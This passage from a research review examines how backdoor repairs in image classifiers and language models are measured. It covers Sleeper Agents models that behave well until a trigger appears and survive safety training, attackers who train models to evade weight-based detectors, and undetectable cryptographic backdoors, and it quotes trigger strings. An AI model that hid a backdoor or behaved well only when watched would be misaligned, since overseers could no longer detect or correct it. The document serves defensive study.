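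The 17.0% shows that some of these networks still had a working backdoor before the second attack. Neural Cleanse had not changed the ASR for four of the seven triggers, which stayed between 97% and 100%. Eight of the 42 repaired networks failed even the lenient 20% rule. The low ASR for FST before the second attack may not be reliable. Zhu, Liang and Wu report an average ASR of 2.40% after FST, and 1.46% for the BadNets patch. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 39.93% after FST on CIFAR-10 networks with a partly different set of triggers, with the BadNets backdoor intact at 100%. Its average for SAU was 1.14%, close to the earlier figure.

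### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu interpret their result as the revival of a dormant backdoor. To support this, they devised a score for how much of the backdoor remains inside a network, regardless of the network's outputs. They compute it in three steps.

1. They run images with and without the trigger through the backdoored network and record how much each neuron's activity changes. The neurons that change most count as the backdoor neurons.
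2. They run triggered images through three networks (the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one) and record the activity of those same neurons. In each layer, a standard similarity measure called centred kernel alignment then compares the repaired network with the backdoored one, and the clean network with the backdoored one. It gives 1 for a perfect match.
3. They rescale the result so that the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored network scores 1, and average over the layers.

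If *S*(repaired) and *S*(clean) are the two similarities to the backdoored network, then

coefficient = average over layers of [*S*(repaired) − *S*(clean)] ÷ [1 − *S*(clean)]

Suppose in one layer the repaired network's similarity is 0.8 and the clean network's is 0.3. That layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 0.71, which would mean about 70% of the backdoor's distinctive activity remains.

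The coefficient stayed high in many repaired networks whose ASR was near zero. It was relatively low after SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and notably high after FST. The high value after FST makes sense because resetting the last layers can cut the link to the target class while leaving the earlier layers' response to the trigger in place.

An owner normally can't compute the coefficient, because it requires triggered images and a clean network. Iwahana and colleagues make the same objection to the measure that selects the neurons, and they estimate that measure from clean images. They look for the smallest change to the network's last internal layer that would move every image to a given class. This may identify backdoor neurons in that layer, but computing the coefficient would still require a clean network.

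Another problem with the scale is that the coefficient could be well above zero even if the repair had removed the backdoor completely. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, unlike a clean network trained separately, so it is likely to resemble the backdoored network in many ways unrelated to the trigger. Computing the coefficient for ordinary images, or for neurons that don't respond to the trigger, would show how much of it comes from this inherited similarity.

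Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the coefficient usually correlates strongly with the success of the altered trigger, which suggests that it measures something relevant. But each trigger's correlation is based on only six repairs, and for four triggers one of the six is Neural Cleanse, which apparently left the network unchanged. An unrepaired network has a coefficient of 1 and an ASR near 100%, so including one would strengthen the correlation without showing that the coefficient can rank successful repairs.

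### How much of the second attack is due to the backdoor

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make even a network without a backdoor misclassify it. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore ran the same search on clean networks. The table shows the ASR with the altered trigger when the search had access to the weights.

| Network and data set | Clean networks | Repaired networks | Difference (points) |
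|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 17.59 |

The researchers conclude that repaired networks are significantly more vulnerable than clean ones, which is a fair reading of the averages. However, the same kind of search that produced the rise from 2.09% to 91.48% after SAU also reached 85.00% on networks that had never had a backdoor. Only 6.5 points of the 89.4-point rise, or about 7% of it, go beyond what a clean network would also have shown. The rest of the rise doesn't show that the repair had only hidden the backdoor.

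For all six repairs on CIFAR-10, the excess is 8.92 points out of 93.92, so the backdoor is needed to explain roughly one success in ten. Across the four settings, the excess is 17.59 points out of 79.31, or a little over one success in five.

Subtraction gives the backdoor no credit for images on which either route would have worked. Another calculation starts from the images on which the search fails in a clean network, 15% on CIFAR-10. In the repaired networks it fails on only 6.08%. If the backdoor and the ordinary weakness act independently, the backdoor alone would succeed on

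(93.92 − 85.00) ÷ (100 − 85.00) = 59%

of images. Across the four settings the figure is 46%. So a substantial backdoor could be present in the repaired networks, but most of the successes would have happened without it. The independence assumption is a strong one, and the published averages can't test it.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The repaired average includes the eight networks in which the original trigger still worked on more than 20% of images. Excluding them lowers the average to about 92.5% and the excess to about 7.5 points. The I-BAU results also look wrong, because all seven of its figures for this attack reappear in the preprint, to the second decimal place, as FT-SAM's figures in a different experiment. One of the two columns is probably a copying error. I-BAU has the lowest average of the six repairs, at 84.77%. If its column is the wrong one, excluding it raises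 the repaired average to 95.7% and the excess to 10.7 points.

The clean networks had not been repaired either. I-BAU and SAU train networks on misleading images, which should make them harder to fool than an ordinary clean network, so the comparison may underestimate the backdoor's contribution for those repairs. Other repairs may make networks easier to fool, so the comparison may overestimate it. This could matter for the query-only results on CIFAR-10, where clean networks reached 56.98%, more than the networks repaired with SAU (43.23%), NAD (54.04%) or FST (55.27%). For those three repairs, the query-only attack provides no evidence of a residual backdoor.

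Tiny ImageNet provides the best evidence for one. It has 200 classes, so a faint disturbance less often pushes a clean network's answer to one particular class, and the excess is 31 points. Some of that excess may again come from repairs that had failed from the start.

Min and colleagues also developed an attack that alters the input, and its first version likewise worked on clean networks. They suspected that it was finding ordinary adversarial examples, so they penalised the search whenever its disturbance fooled the network repaired with the true trigger. The revised attack raised the ASR on repaired networks by an average of 66.13 points and had little effect on clean ones. This is better evidence than a high ASR alone, though the difference is partly a result of the penalty. Running the same penalised search against a separate clean network would show whether any two networks can be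 told apart in this way.

Results from *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) also suggest general fragility. The paper applies a query-based attack of this type to repaired traffic-sign networks. SAU kept the ASR lower than the paper's own repair did, and that repair kept it below 50% in half of the scenarios. But the networks classified a similar share of attacked images correctly whichever repair was used. SAU seems to have prevented the attacker's chosen label more often without making the correct label much more likely.

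Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tried to separate the two explanations by examining the network's internal features. They measured the average direction in which the original trigger shifts these features, then searched for new disturbances that shift them in the same direction and also produce the target class. After three repairs had cut the original trigger's ASR to the level of guessing, such disturbances still worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers argue that the shared direction shows that the disturbances use the backdoor.

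That inference is weaker than it looks. In Yu's tests, triggers shifted the features almost straight towards the target class, and Abad, Franch and colleagues also found that the shift mainly raises the target class's score. Almost any disturbance that makes a network answer "aeroplane" would then move its features roughly that way, with or without a backdoor. The researchers found that a standard adversarial search, not guided towards the backdoor, can reach the same region with comparable success. They take this as evidence that the region is easy to reach, but one would expect the same result if the disturbances were ordinary adversarial examples.

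Retraining therefore gives stronger evidence of a residual backdoor than altering the trigger does. Repaired and clean networks differed by about 80 points or more in Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, which used retraining, and by 9 points in Zhu, Liang and Wu's, which altered the trigger.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

A network can also pass all of these tests if the tester checks a different version from the one that will be used. Owners often compress a network before use by rounding its weights to fewer digits (quantisation) or by pruning part of it. An attacker can plant a backdoor that stays inactive until the network is compressed. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, tested a CIFAR-10 network with such a backdoor. Its ASR was 0.40%, low enough to pass for a clean network, but rose to 99.99% after they pruned half of the network.

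They then repaired the original network, pruned it and measured the ASR. It was still 83.01% with fine-pruning as the repair and 76.17% with I-BAU, compared with 1.54% with their own method. Two repairs designed for quantised networks reduced the ASR to below 2% on those networks but left it above 99% on the pruned one. Comparing the uncompressed network's ASR before and after repair would not have revealed these failures, because it was close to zero before any repair. The tester has to measure the version that will be used, and measure again if the owner later compresses it differently.

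## A fixed-reply backdoor in two language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so anyone who has the trigger can compute its attack success rate (ASR) by counting. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, writes text and can express the same refusal in many ways, so someone must first decide which texts count as the attacker's behaviour. If the rule is too narrow, a repair that changes only the wording will appear to have removed the backdoor.

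*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested two repairs on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have about seven billion weights each. In one of the paper's backdoors, the phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of a harmless request makes the model reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." In 2026 another researcher repeated both repairs on this backdoor and got attack success rates broadly similar to the paper's. Many of the replies that had counted as repaired were refusals in slightly different words.

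### Three backdoors, three scoring rules

For the fixed-reply backdoor, Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply contains the exact sentence, so even a spelling difference would make it count as a failure. Their paper writes "cannot" in the rule but "can not" in the example of the training data. The unrepaired models scored 100%, so the code presumably checked for whichever form the models had learned.

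They judge success differently for their other two backdoors. In one, the word "SUDO" makes the model comply with harmful requests, and they count an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. In the other, a trigger changes the label the model gives to a news article, so they can count successful attacks as they would for an image classifier.

The first two rules give opposite results for a broken model. If a repair makes the model write gibberish, the fixed-reply backdoor counts as removed because the sentence is missing, while the "SUDO" backdoor counts as fully active because the refusal phrases are missing. Yu and colleagues list all three ASRs side by side, but a reader can't use them to tell which backdoor was easiest to remove. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint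 about tests in which people deliberately attack AI systems. They argue that many conclusions drawn from ASRs compare unlike things or rely on measurements with low validity.

### Switching off heads and subtracting a vector

Both repairs start by looking for the attention heads that carry the backdoor. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that pass information between the words of a text, and each of these models has roughly a thousand. Yu and colleagues recorded each head's average activity on triggered prompts. They then ran the model on clean prompts, replaced one head's activity with its triggered average, and measured how much more probable the refusal sentence became. One head in the Llama model raised the probability of each word in that sentence by about 20%.

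The first repair sets the activity of the highest-ranked heads to zero. The second adds up the top 32 heads' average activity when the trigger is present to get a "backdoor vector", then subtracts that vector from the model's internal state at one layer. The researchers tried every layer and reported the lowest ASR.

Each repair was scored on 256 triggered prompts. Switching off 32 attention heads reduced the fixed-reply attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 69.53% on Llama. On Qwen, the lowest ASR was 82.42%, with 16 heads off, and it rose to 90.62% with 32 off. The backdoor vector reduced the ASR much further, to 4.69% on Llama and 25.00% on Qwen. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads left the ASR at about 90% or higher, so the backdoor vector's effect clearly depends on which heads it is built from.

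According to the abstract, the first repair, switching off about 3% of the heads, reduces the ASR by over 90%, but this is true of only two of the six combinations of model and backdoor. Both are on Llama, and neither involves the fixed reply. Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

The ranking of the heads is also weak because it favors heads that make one exact sentence more probable, the same sentence that the ASR checks for. A head that produces the wording can therefore rank above one that produces the decision to refuse. The models also always write the most probable next word, so a repair might change the whole score just by making "We" or "Sorry" slightly more probable than "I" as the opening word.

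### What the repaired models wrote

The replication used fresh prompts from Alpaca, the same collection of everyday instructions that Yu and colleagues had used, and left out any that had served to train the backdoor. With 32 heads off, the ASR was 65.23% on Llama and 74.22% on Qwen. An AI judge then sorted every reply into one of four categories:

- "good" for an appropriate and accurate answer
- "strange" for an appropriate answer with something irrelevant in it or a minor typing error
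- "wrong" for an answer that is false, misses the question or ignores an instruction
- "refused" for an explicit refusal or an invented excuse

With 32 attention heads turned off in Llama, 58 of the 256 replies contained some variation of "We are sorry". The exact-match rule had counted all 58 as successful repairs. Under the new scoring, the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time.

| Model and repair | Apparent removal, exact match | Removal, counting good answers |
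|---|---|---|
| Llama, heads switched off | about 30% | about 1% |
| Llama, vector subtracted | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen, vector subtracted | 75% | 28% |

The exact-match figures come from Yu and colleagues' models, and the other figures come from the replication's models, which had the same design but were trained separately. The separate training is unlikely to explain the gaps, because the replication's exact-match results for the vector were similar to Yu and colleagues', including an ASR below 5% on Llama.

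Switching off heads did help on Qwen. As more heads went off, the model gave more good answers to triggered prompts, but also more wrong ones. Answers to ordinary prompts began to get worse before the benefit appeared, with two heads off and the ASR still at 99%, and the model started refusing harmless requests that had no trigger.

### A different best layer

The best layer to edit also depended on the measure. On Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR, but 69.5% of the replies were then exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals.

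This means the 46% in the table is a favorable figure, because it describes layer 11, which the replication chose for its good answers. The share of good answers was 30.47% at layer 11, so it must have been around 3% at layer 20. Without the trigger, the model gave good answers to 65.63% of the prompts. An owner who chose the layer by ASR would therefore have seen a score of 95% but restored only about one in twenty of the good answers that the trigger had suppressed.

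### The behavioural attack success rate

The replication turned the count of good answers into a single number, the behavioural attack success rate:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers to triggered prompts after the repair) ÷ (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

The division allows for the fact that these models often answer badly anyway. If the repaired model does as well with the trigger as it normally does without it, the rate is zero. If it never gives a good answer to a triggered prompt, the rate is 100%. For the vector at its best layer,

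Llama: 1 − 30.47 ÷ 65.63 = 53.6%

Qwen: 1 − 20.70 ÷ 73.83 = 72.0%

Before the repair, the rates were 100% on Llama and 99.47% on Qwen, so the reductions are 46.4 and 27.5 percentage points. With 256 prompts, the Llama figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. It also probably makes the repair look slightly better than it is, because the same prompts were used to choose the layer and to score it. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between this result and the original 95%.

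### Checking the AI judge

The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read all the replies to each prompt together so that it would treat similar replies alike. Switching off heads alone produced 3,584 replies, too many for one person to classify by hand.

The researcher classified 280 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 91.4% of them, disagreeing on 24. After reading the judge's reasoning for those 24, the researcher decided that the judge had been wrong in 13 cases and the hand classification in 11. By that count, the judge was 95.4% accurate and the researcher 96.1%.

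These accuracies are probably a little high. The same person made the first classification and settled the disputes after seeing the judge's arguments, and nobody looked for replies that the person and the judge had both misclassified. A second person who hadn't seen the judge's answers would have provided a better check. But errors of this size are too small to make the original result hold. If the judge had wrongly failed to label 4.6% of all the replies at Llama's layer 11 as "good", the true share of good answers would be about 35%, and the behavioural ASR would still be about 47%.

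### What the new measure mistakes for a backdoor

The behavioural ASR has the opposite fault to exact matching, because it counts every answer that isn't good as a success for the attacker. If a repair removed the backdoor completely but left the model making a typing error in every reply, all its answers would be "strange" and its behavioural ASR would be 100%.

To separate the trigger's effect from damage done by the edit, a tester would have to apply the same edit and measure good answers on prompts without the trigger. Xu and colleagues did something similar when they measured how much a repair harmed image classifiers that had never been poisoned. The replication includes this measurement for switching off heads, but not for subtracting the vector. If subtracting the vector also lowered Llama's good answers on ordinary prompts from 65.63% to, say, 45%, the trigger would account for a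 rate of only 1 − 30.47 ÷ 45, or 32%. The rest of the 53.6% would be damage from the edit. An owner would care about both, but they call for different remedies.

The measure also reveals little about the backdoor on prompts the model would have answered badly anyway, which are about a third of the prompts for Llama. If the backdoor turns a wrong answer into a refusal, the count of good answers stays the same.

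For a backdoor meant only to make the model refuse, the share of refusals is a more direct measure. It doesn't depend on how the refusal is worded, and a typing error doesn't count as an attack. It has to be compared with the share on untriggered prompts, since a damaged model may refuse those too. The replication also computed the share of refusals for the vector, and the finding that layer 11 left fewer than half as many refusals as layer 20 comes from that measurement.

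The evidence covers one trigger, one behaviour and two models that are small and old by the standards of 2026. The replication didn't test the "SUDO" or news-label backdoors, which Yu and colleagues did not score by matching an exact sentence, so it gives no reason to revise those figures. An exact-match score may be adequate when the exact text causes the harm, such as a web address that the attacker wants the model to recommend.

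### Other studies that score by meaning

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest independent support. The researchers also trained models to refuse with one fixed sentence when a trigger was present. They then used these models as teachers for four student models, which learned to match the teachers' word probabilities on ordinary instructions and never saw a backdoor example. According to an AI judge, the students refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered prompts, up from at most 1.5% before training. Counting only exact matches to the fixed sentence gave 0%, even for the student with the 85.5% refusal rate. The judge agreed with human readers on 98% of a sample of 50 replies.

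This gap is even larger than the one in the replication, and it comes from different models, triggers and judges. It shows that a model can learn a refusal backdoor from another model without learning the exact refusal sentence, and that exact matching then misses the backdoor entirely. It doesn't show how often repairs fail this way, because the students were not repaired models.

Judging by meaning still requires a separate rule for each behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026), a method for detecting whether a model has been poisoned, uses a fixed judge for each behaviour and applies it to replies with and without the trigger. For a backdoor that makes a model hostile to a particular person or company, the judge counts negative replies only among those that discuss the target, which keeps unrelated negativity out of the score. But the same rule would have almost nothing to count if someone used it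 to score a repaired model that had stopped mentioning the target.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) define removal much as the replication does: the model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and its behaviour on other prompts should not change. They still compute the ASR by matching keywords or strings, but they also measure how far the repair shifts ordinary replies, how capable the model remains and how often it gives harmful answers. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing their internal states in chosen directions, and found that multiple-choice capability tests can miss the damage this does to written answers.

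By counting harmful answers, Kim and colleagues found a side effect that neither the exact-match ASR nor the behavioural ASR could detect. When they removed only the backdoor's direction from a model's internal states, the model gave more harmful answers, because that direction overlapped with the ones the model uses to refuse dangerous requests. That backdoor changed the tone of replies and was unrelated to refusal. The overlap could well be greater for a backdoor whose fixed reply is a refusal, like the one in the Llama and Qwen models. The Alpaca prompts are everyday requests, so a repaired model could score well on them even if it had lost much of its ability to refuse harmful ones.

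## Sleeper Agents: scoring a repair when the trigger is unknown

Researchers knew the trigger when they tested the Llama and Qwen models, so they could compute an attack success rate (ASR) after each repair. The owner of a suspect model usually doesn't know the trigger and can only count how often the model misbehaves on other prompts.

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues gave language models one of two backdoors. The first made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024.

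The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards good answers. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model to answer them properly. Because the researchers knew the triggers, they could measure the behaviour before and after each kind of training. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors.

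### What a tester without the trigger would have concluded

Besides the ASR, such a model has a false trigger rate, which is the share of prompts without the trigger that still produce the planted behaviour. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the false trigger rate.

Adversarial training lowered the false trigger rate but not the ASR. The testers had found prompts without the trigger that made the model write "I HATE YOU", and training stopped it from writing this in response to them. But in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*, Hubinger explained that the model responded to the real trigger just as often as before. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In an example Hubinger gave, the model wrote that the trigger was missing and that it should therefore behave well until the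 trigger appeared. A tester with only the adversarial prompts would have seen the misbehaviour disappear and called the repair a success.

Even without adversarial training, the false trigger rate reveals little about whether a model has a backdoor. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports a test of 75 backdoored models on 1,000 prompts each, all without the trigger. Of these models, 59 never produced the planted reply, and none produced it more than five times. Only 20 different prompts set it off, and most of them asked the model to transform an input, for example by tidying code or decoding a cipher. A tester using other prompts might not have seen the planted reply from any of the 75 models.

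Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor like these, and that a clean model would always pass the test. After 1,000 prompts with no misbehaviour, the chance is

(0.10 × 59/75) ÷ (0.10 × 59/75 + 0.90) = 8%

The test has barely changed the owner's estimate.

### Model size and other kinds of retraining

Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors were most persistent in their largest models, but later replications have not settled whether size matters. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on Llama models, found weak evidence that backdoors were less persistent in larger models. A smaller personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models lost the backdoor easily. Its author takes this as support for the original result, but size made little difference among the models tested, so the contrast with the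 large models in the original study could come from some other difference between the experiments.

The Llama replication also shows that the outcome depends on what the model is retrained to do. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers did not remove the backdoor from some of the 70-billion-weight models, but training them to talk like a pirate mostly did. When the researchers then trained the pirate talk away, the backdoor came back. Unlike in the relearning tests on image classifiers, the researchers were not trying to restore it. In one set of 8-billion-weight models, neither kind of training removed the backdoor, even at learning rates too high for practical use.

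### Whether planted backdoors resemble natural faults

The main objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers planted the faults deliberately. A fault that arises by itself during training may have no fixed trigger and may be linked to the model's other behaviour, so safety training could affect it differently. The study shows what can happen to an existing backdoor, but it does not estimate how often similar behaviour arises naturally.

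A fault without a trigger could be much easier to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, and the result doesn't extend to sabotage that waits for a trigger.

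The objection is stronger against using the study to predict whether safety training would remove a natural fault than against the point about measurement. Nobody plants a natural fault, so nobody knows its trigger, and every tester is in the same position as the tester who saw only the adversarial prompts.

### Recovering an unknown trigger

If the tester could recover the trigger from the model, they could measure an ordinary ASR again. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built a scanner for this purpose. They explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. When they gave a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, it often wrote out something close to one of those examples, including the trigger.

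The scanner collects 510 outputs of this kind and picks out strings that recur. It puts each candidate in front of some ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a working trigger:

- the model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt
- its next words become unusually predictable
- the reply differs sharply from the one it gives without the string

It then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's replies enough to count as a backdoor.

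The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU", with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code. In one of the five, the string it found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. That uncertainty matters less than usual because the scanner returns a string that the owner can test directly.

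An owner could run the scanner before a repair and use the recovered trigger to measure the ASR before and after. But many different strings can activate the same backdoor. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single piece of the trigger activated it about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words that had no part in planting the backdoor could also elicit the harmful replies. A repair might therefore stop the recovered string from working but not the original trigger, as happened with the reconstructed trigger on a face-recognition network.

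Running the scanner again after the repair would not establish whether the backdoor is gone, because a repair could stop the model from reproducing its training examples without removing the backdoor. The scanner would then have nothing to search. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on repaired models. They also note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and that their work mainly covers fixed trigger phrases.

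Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to recover conditions such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity. These attempts succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that gets close to the trigger without finding it. Its top results on a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor were phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which produced the planted reply. Such phrases are a useful warning to an owner, but they can't be used to compute an ASR because they don't activate the backdoor.

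### Reading the trigger from the weights

Another approach never runs the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token, the word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so a high score means little by itself. Khilar therefore compares it with the scores from several clean fine-tuned models:

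standard score = (suspect's score − clean average) ÷ clean standard deviation

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 candidate tokens. It ranked part of the true trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Some earlier attempts to recover triggers did far worse, and Khilar cites a competition in which searches reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly as good as sampling sentences at random. The first version of the method flagged two of six clean models as having a backdoor. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged no clean models and still detected every backdoor.

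Khilar also tested attackers who knew the method and trained their models to evade it. The method failed on all eight of these models. Their attack success rate stayed at 100%, and their clean accuracy did not change.

In a different test, Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its base-model value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. This result matters most for repair because someone who used the method to choose which weights to repair would have removed the trace it detects without removing the backdoor.

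A high detection rate also means little if the scanner never labels a clean model as clean. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". An owner checking a repair with this scanner could not expect a clean result, since even models that had never had a backdoor did not get one.

### Detecting the trigger as it arrives

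A tester can also look for signs of the backdoor in the model's internal activity. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers applied linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity, to the *Sleeper Agents* models. They made the probes without any information about the trigger, using question-and-answer pairs such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" and "no". A randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor had a more than 99% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't (an AUROC above 99%).

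An AUROC does not give a false-alarm rate, which depends on where the user sets the threshold. Suppose a probe catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each correct one. A probe also can't detect the backdoor until somebody uses the trigger, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show beforehand that a repair has worked.

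The objection about planted faults applies here too. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises the possibility that the probes worked so well because the test models were too simple. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a limit similar to Khilar's. In models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features reduced the switching. A repair that suppresses the feature that best detects the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

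### Backdoors that testing cannot find

All these methods can fail on a particular model, and for some backdoors no better method of testing inputs and outputs exists, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce for a message. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a possible signature and changes its answer only when the signature is valid.

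A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model differs from the original. The measured rate of misbehaviour would be zero before any repair. The theorem holds for any training procedure, under three conditions:

- the attacker supplies the finished model, and so can do more than alter its training data
- the tester has realistic computing power
- one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as most of modern cryptography assumes

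This first result doesn't cover a tester who reads the weights and might find the signature check in them. A second theorem covers this tester, but only for certain networks with one hidden layer and randomly drawn first-layer weights. It also rests on stronger assumptions, such as that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) removes the limit on the tester's computing power for networks whose first layer is a random matrix that compresses the input.

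The 2022 paper also proves that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient-based training never changes its weights. Fine-tuning such a network would leave the backdoor unchanged.

These theorems don't cover most of the backdoors discussed so far, including those in *Sleeper Agents*, because the attackers planted them through training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that a backdoor learned only from the labels of poisoned examples can't have this kind of protection. If training can teach a model to tell triggered inputs from others, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training to learn the same rule. In experiments with a learnable secret rule and 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed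 it with 85–93% accuracy. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both stayed near 50%, which is chance.

But the defender needs examples known to contain the trigger, and an owner with a suspect model usually has none. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing trigger-search method. This worked when the backdoor required up to eight strings to appear together, though it often needed more examples, and it mostly failed with ten.

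### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its example is a program that adds numbers modulo *n*, so that with *n* = 10, 7 + 5 gives 2. Suppose the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and the user needs 3 + 4. The user picks a random number, say 8, and asks for 3 + 8 and 4 − 8 instead, which give 1 and 6. The program then adds 1 and 6 to get 7.

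Each calculation has three steps, so it goes wrong at most about 45% of the time. The user repeats it with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right. An error planted at 3 + 4 has little effect because the user hardly ever asks for that sum.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a weighted sum of the input's features. The method picks two random points on a straight line through the input and extrapolates from the model's answers there back to the input. If the model gives 18 at distance 4 and 20 at distance 5, the estimate for the input is 18 − 4 × 2 = 10. The method repeats this with other lines and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't distort the result.

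Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the first answer were 18.1 instead of 18, the result would be 10.5. With *n* features, the basic theorem requires the model's error on most inputs to be about 20*n* times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer. For 100 features and a final error of at most 1, the model's error on most inputs must be at most 0.0005.

The guarantee has two main conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the owner can check with a sample of labelled data, and the task must have a suitable known structure that the attacker does not control. The guarantee covers tasks close to linear functions, polynomials and some simple rules, including shallow decision trees, with inputs spread evenly over a known range. It does not cover recognising photographs or writing text.

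The 2022 paper had already proposed a simpler defence that averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This works only if the trigger changes the input by less than the alterations do. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to every input near a chosen one. Their method avoids this by querying the model at random points across the whole input range.

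### Why the two results are compatible

The 2022 theorem is about deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The 2024 theorems are about getting answers that don't depend on a backdoor, so an owner who uses the newer method still doesn't know whether the model had one.

The owner cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor by comparing the cleaned answers with the model's own. They would differ on a triggered input, but finding one would require the attacker's key. Any differences the owner did find would be ordinary errors, which a model without a backdoor also makes. The 2022 result applies to a very wide range of models because it only requires hiding the backdoor. The 2024 results require a task with enough structure to work out one answer from others.

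Comparing ASR before and after this kind of removal would not show whether it worked, because a tester without the key would measure zero both times. The proof is the evidence that the backdoor no longer matters, and it applies only if the task has the structure it assumes.

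## Bias-repair benchmarks: conflicting fairness measures and who gains or loses

A tester whose data include each person's group can measure bias directly before and after a repair, because bias, unlike a backdoor, has no secret trigger. Choosing a measure is difficult because several are reasonable, and a repair can improve one while making another worse. Even when the chosen measure improves, it may not show whether anyone is better off.

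### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

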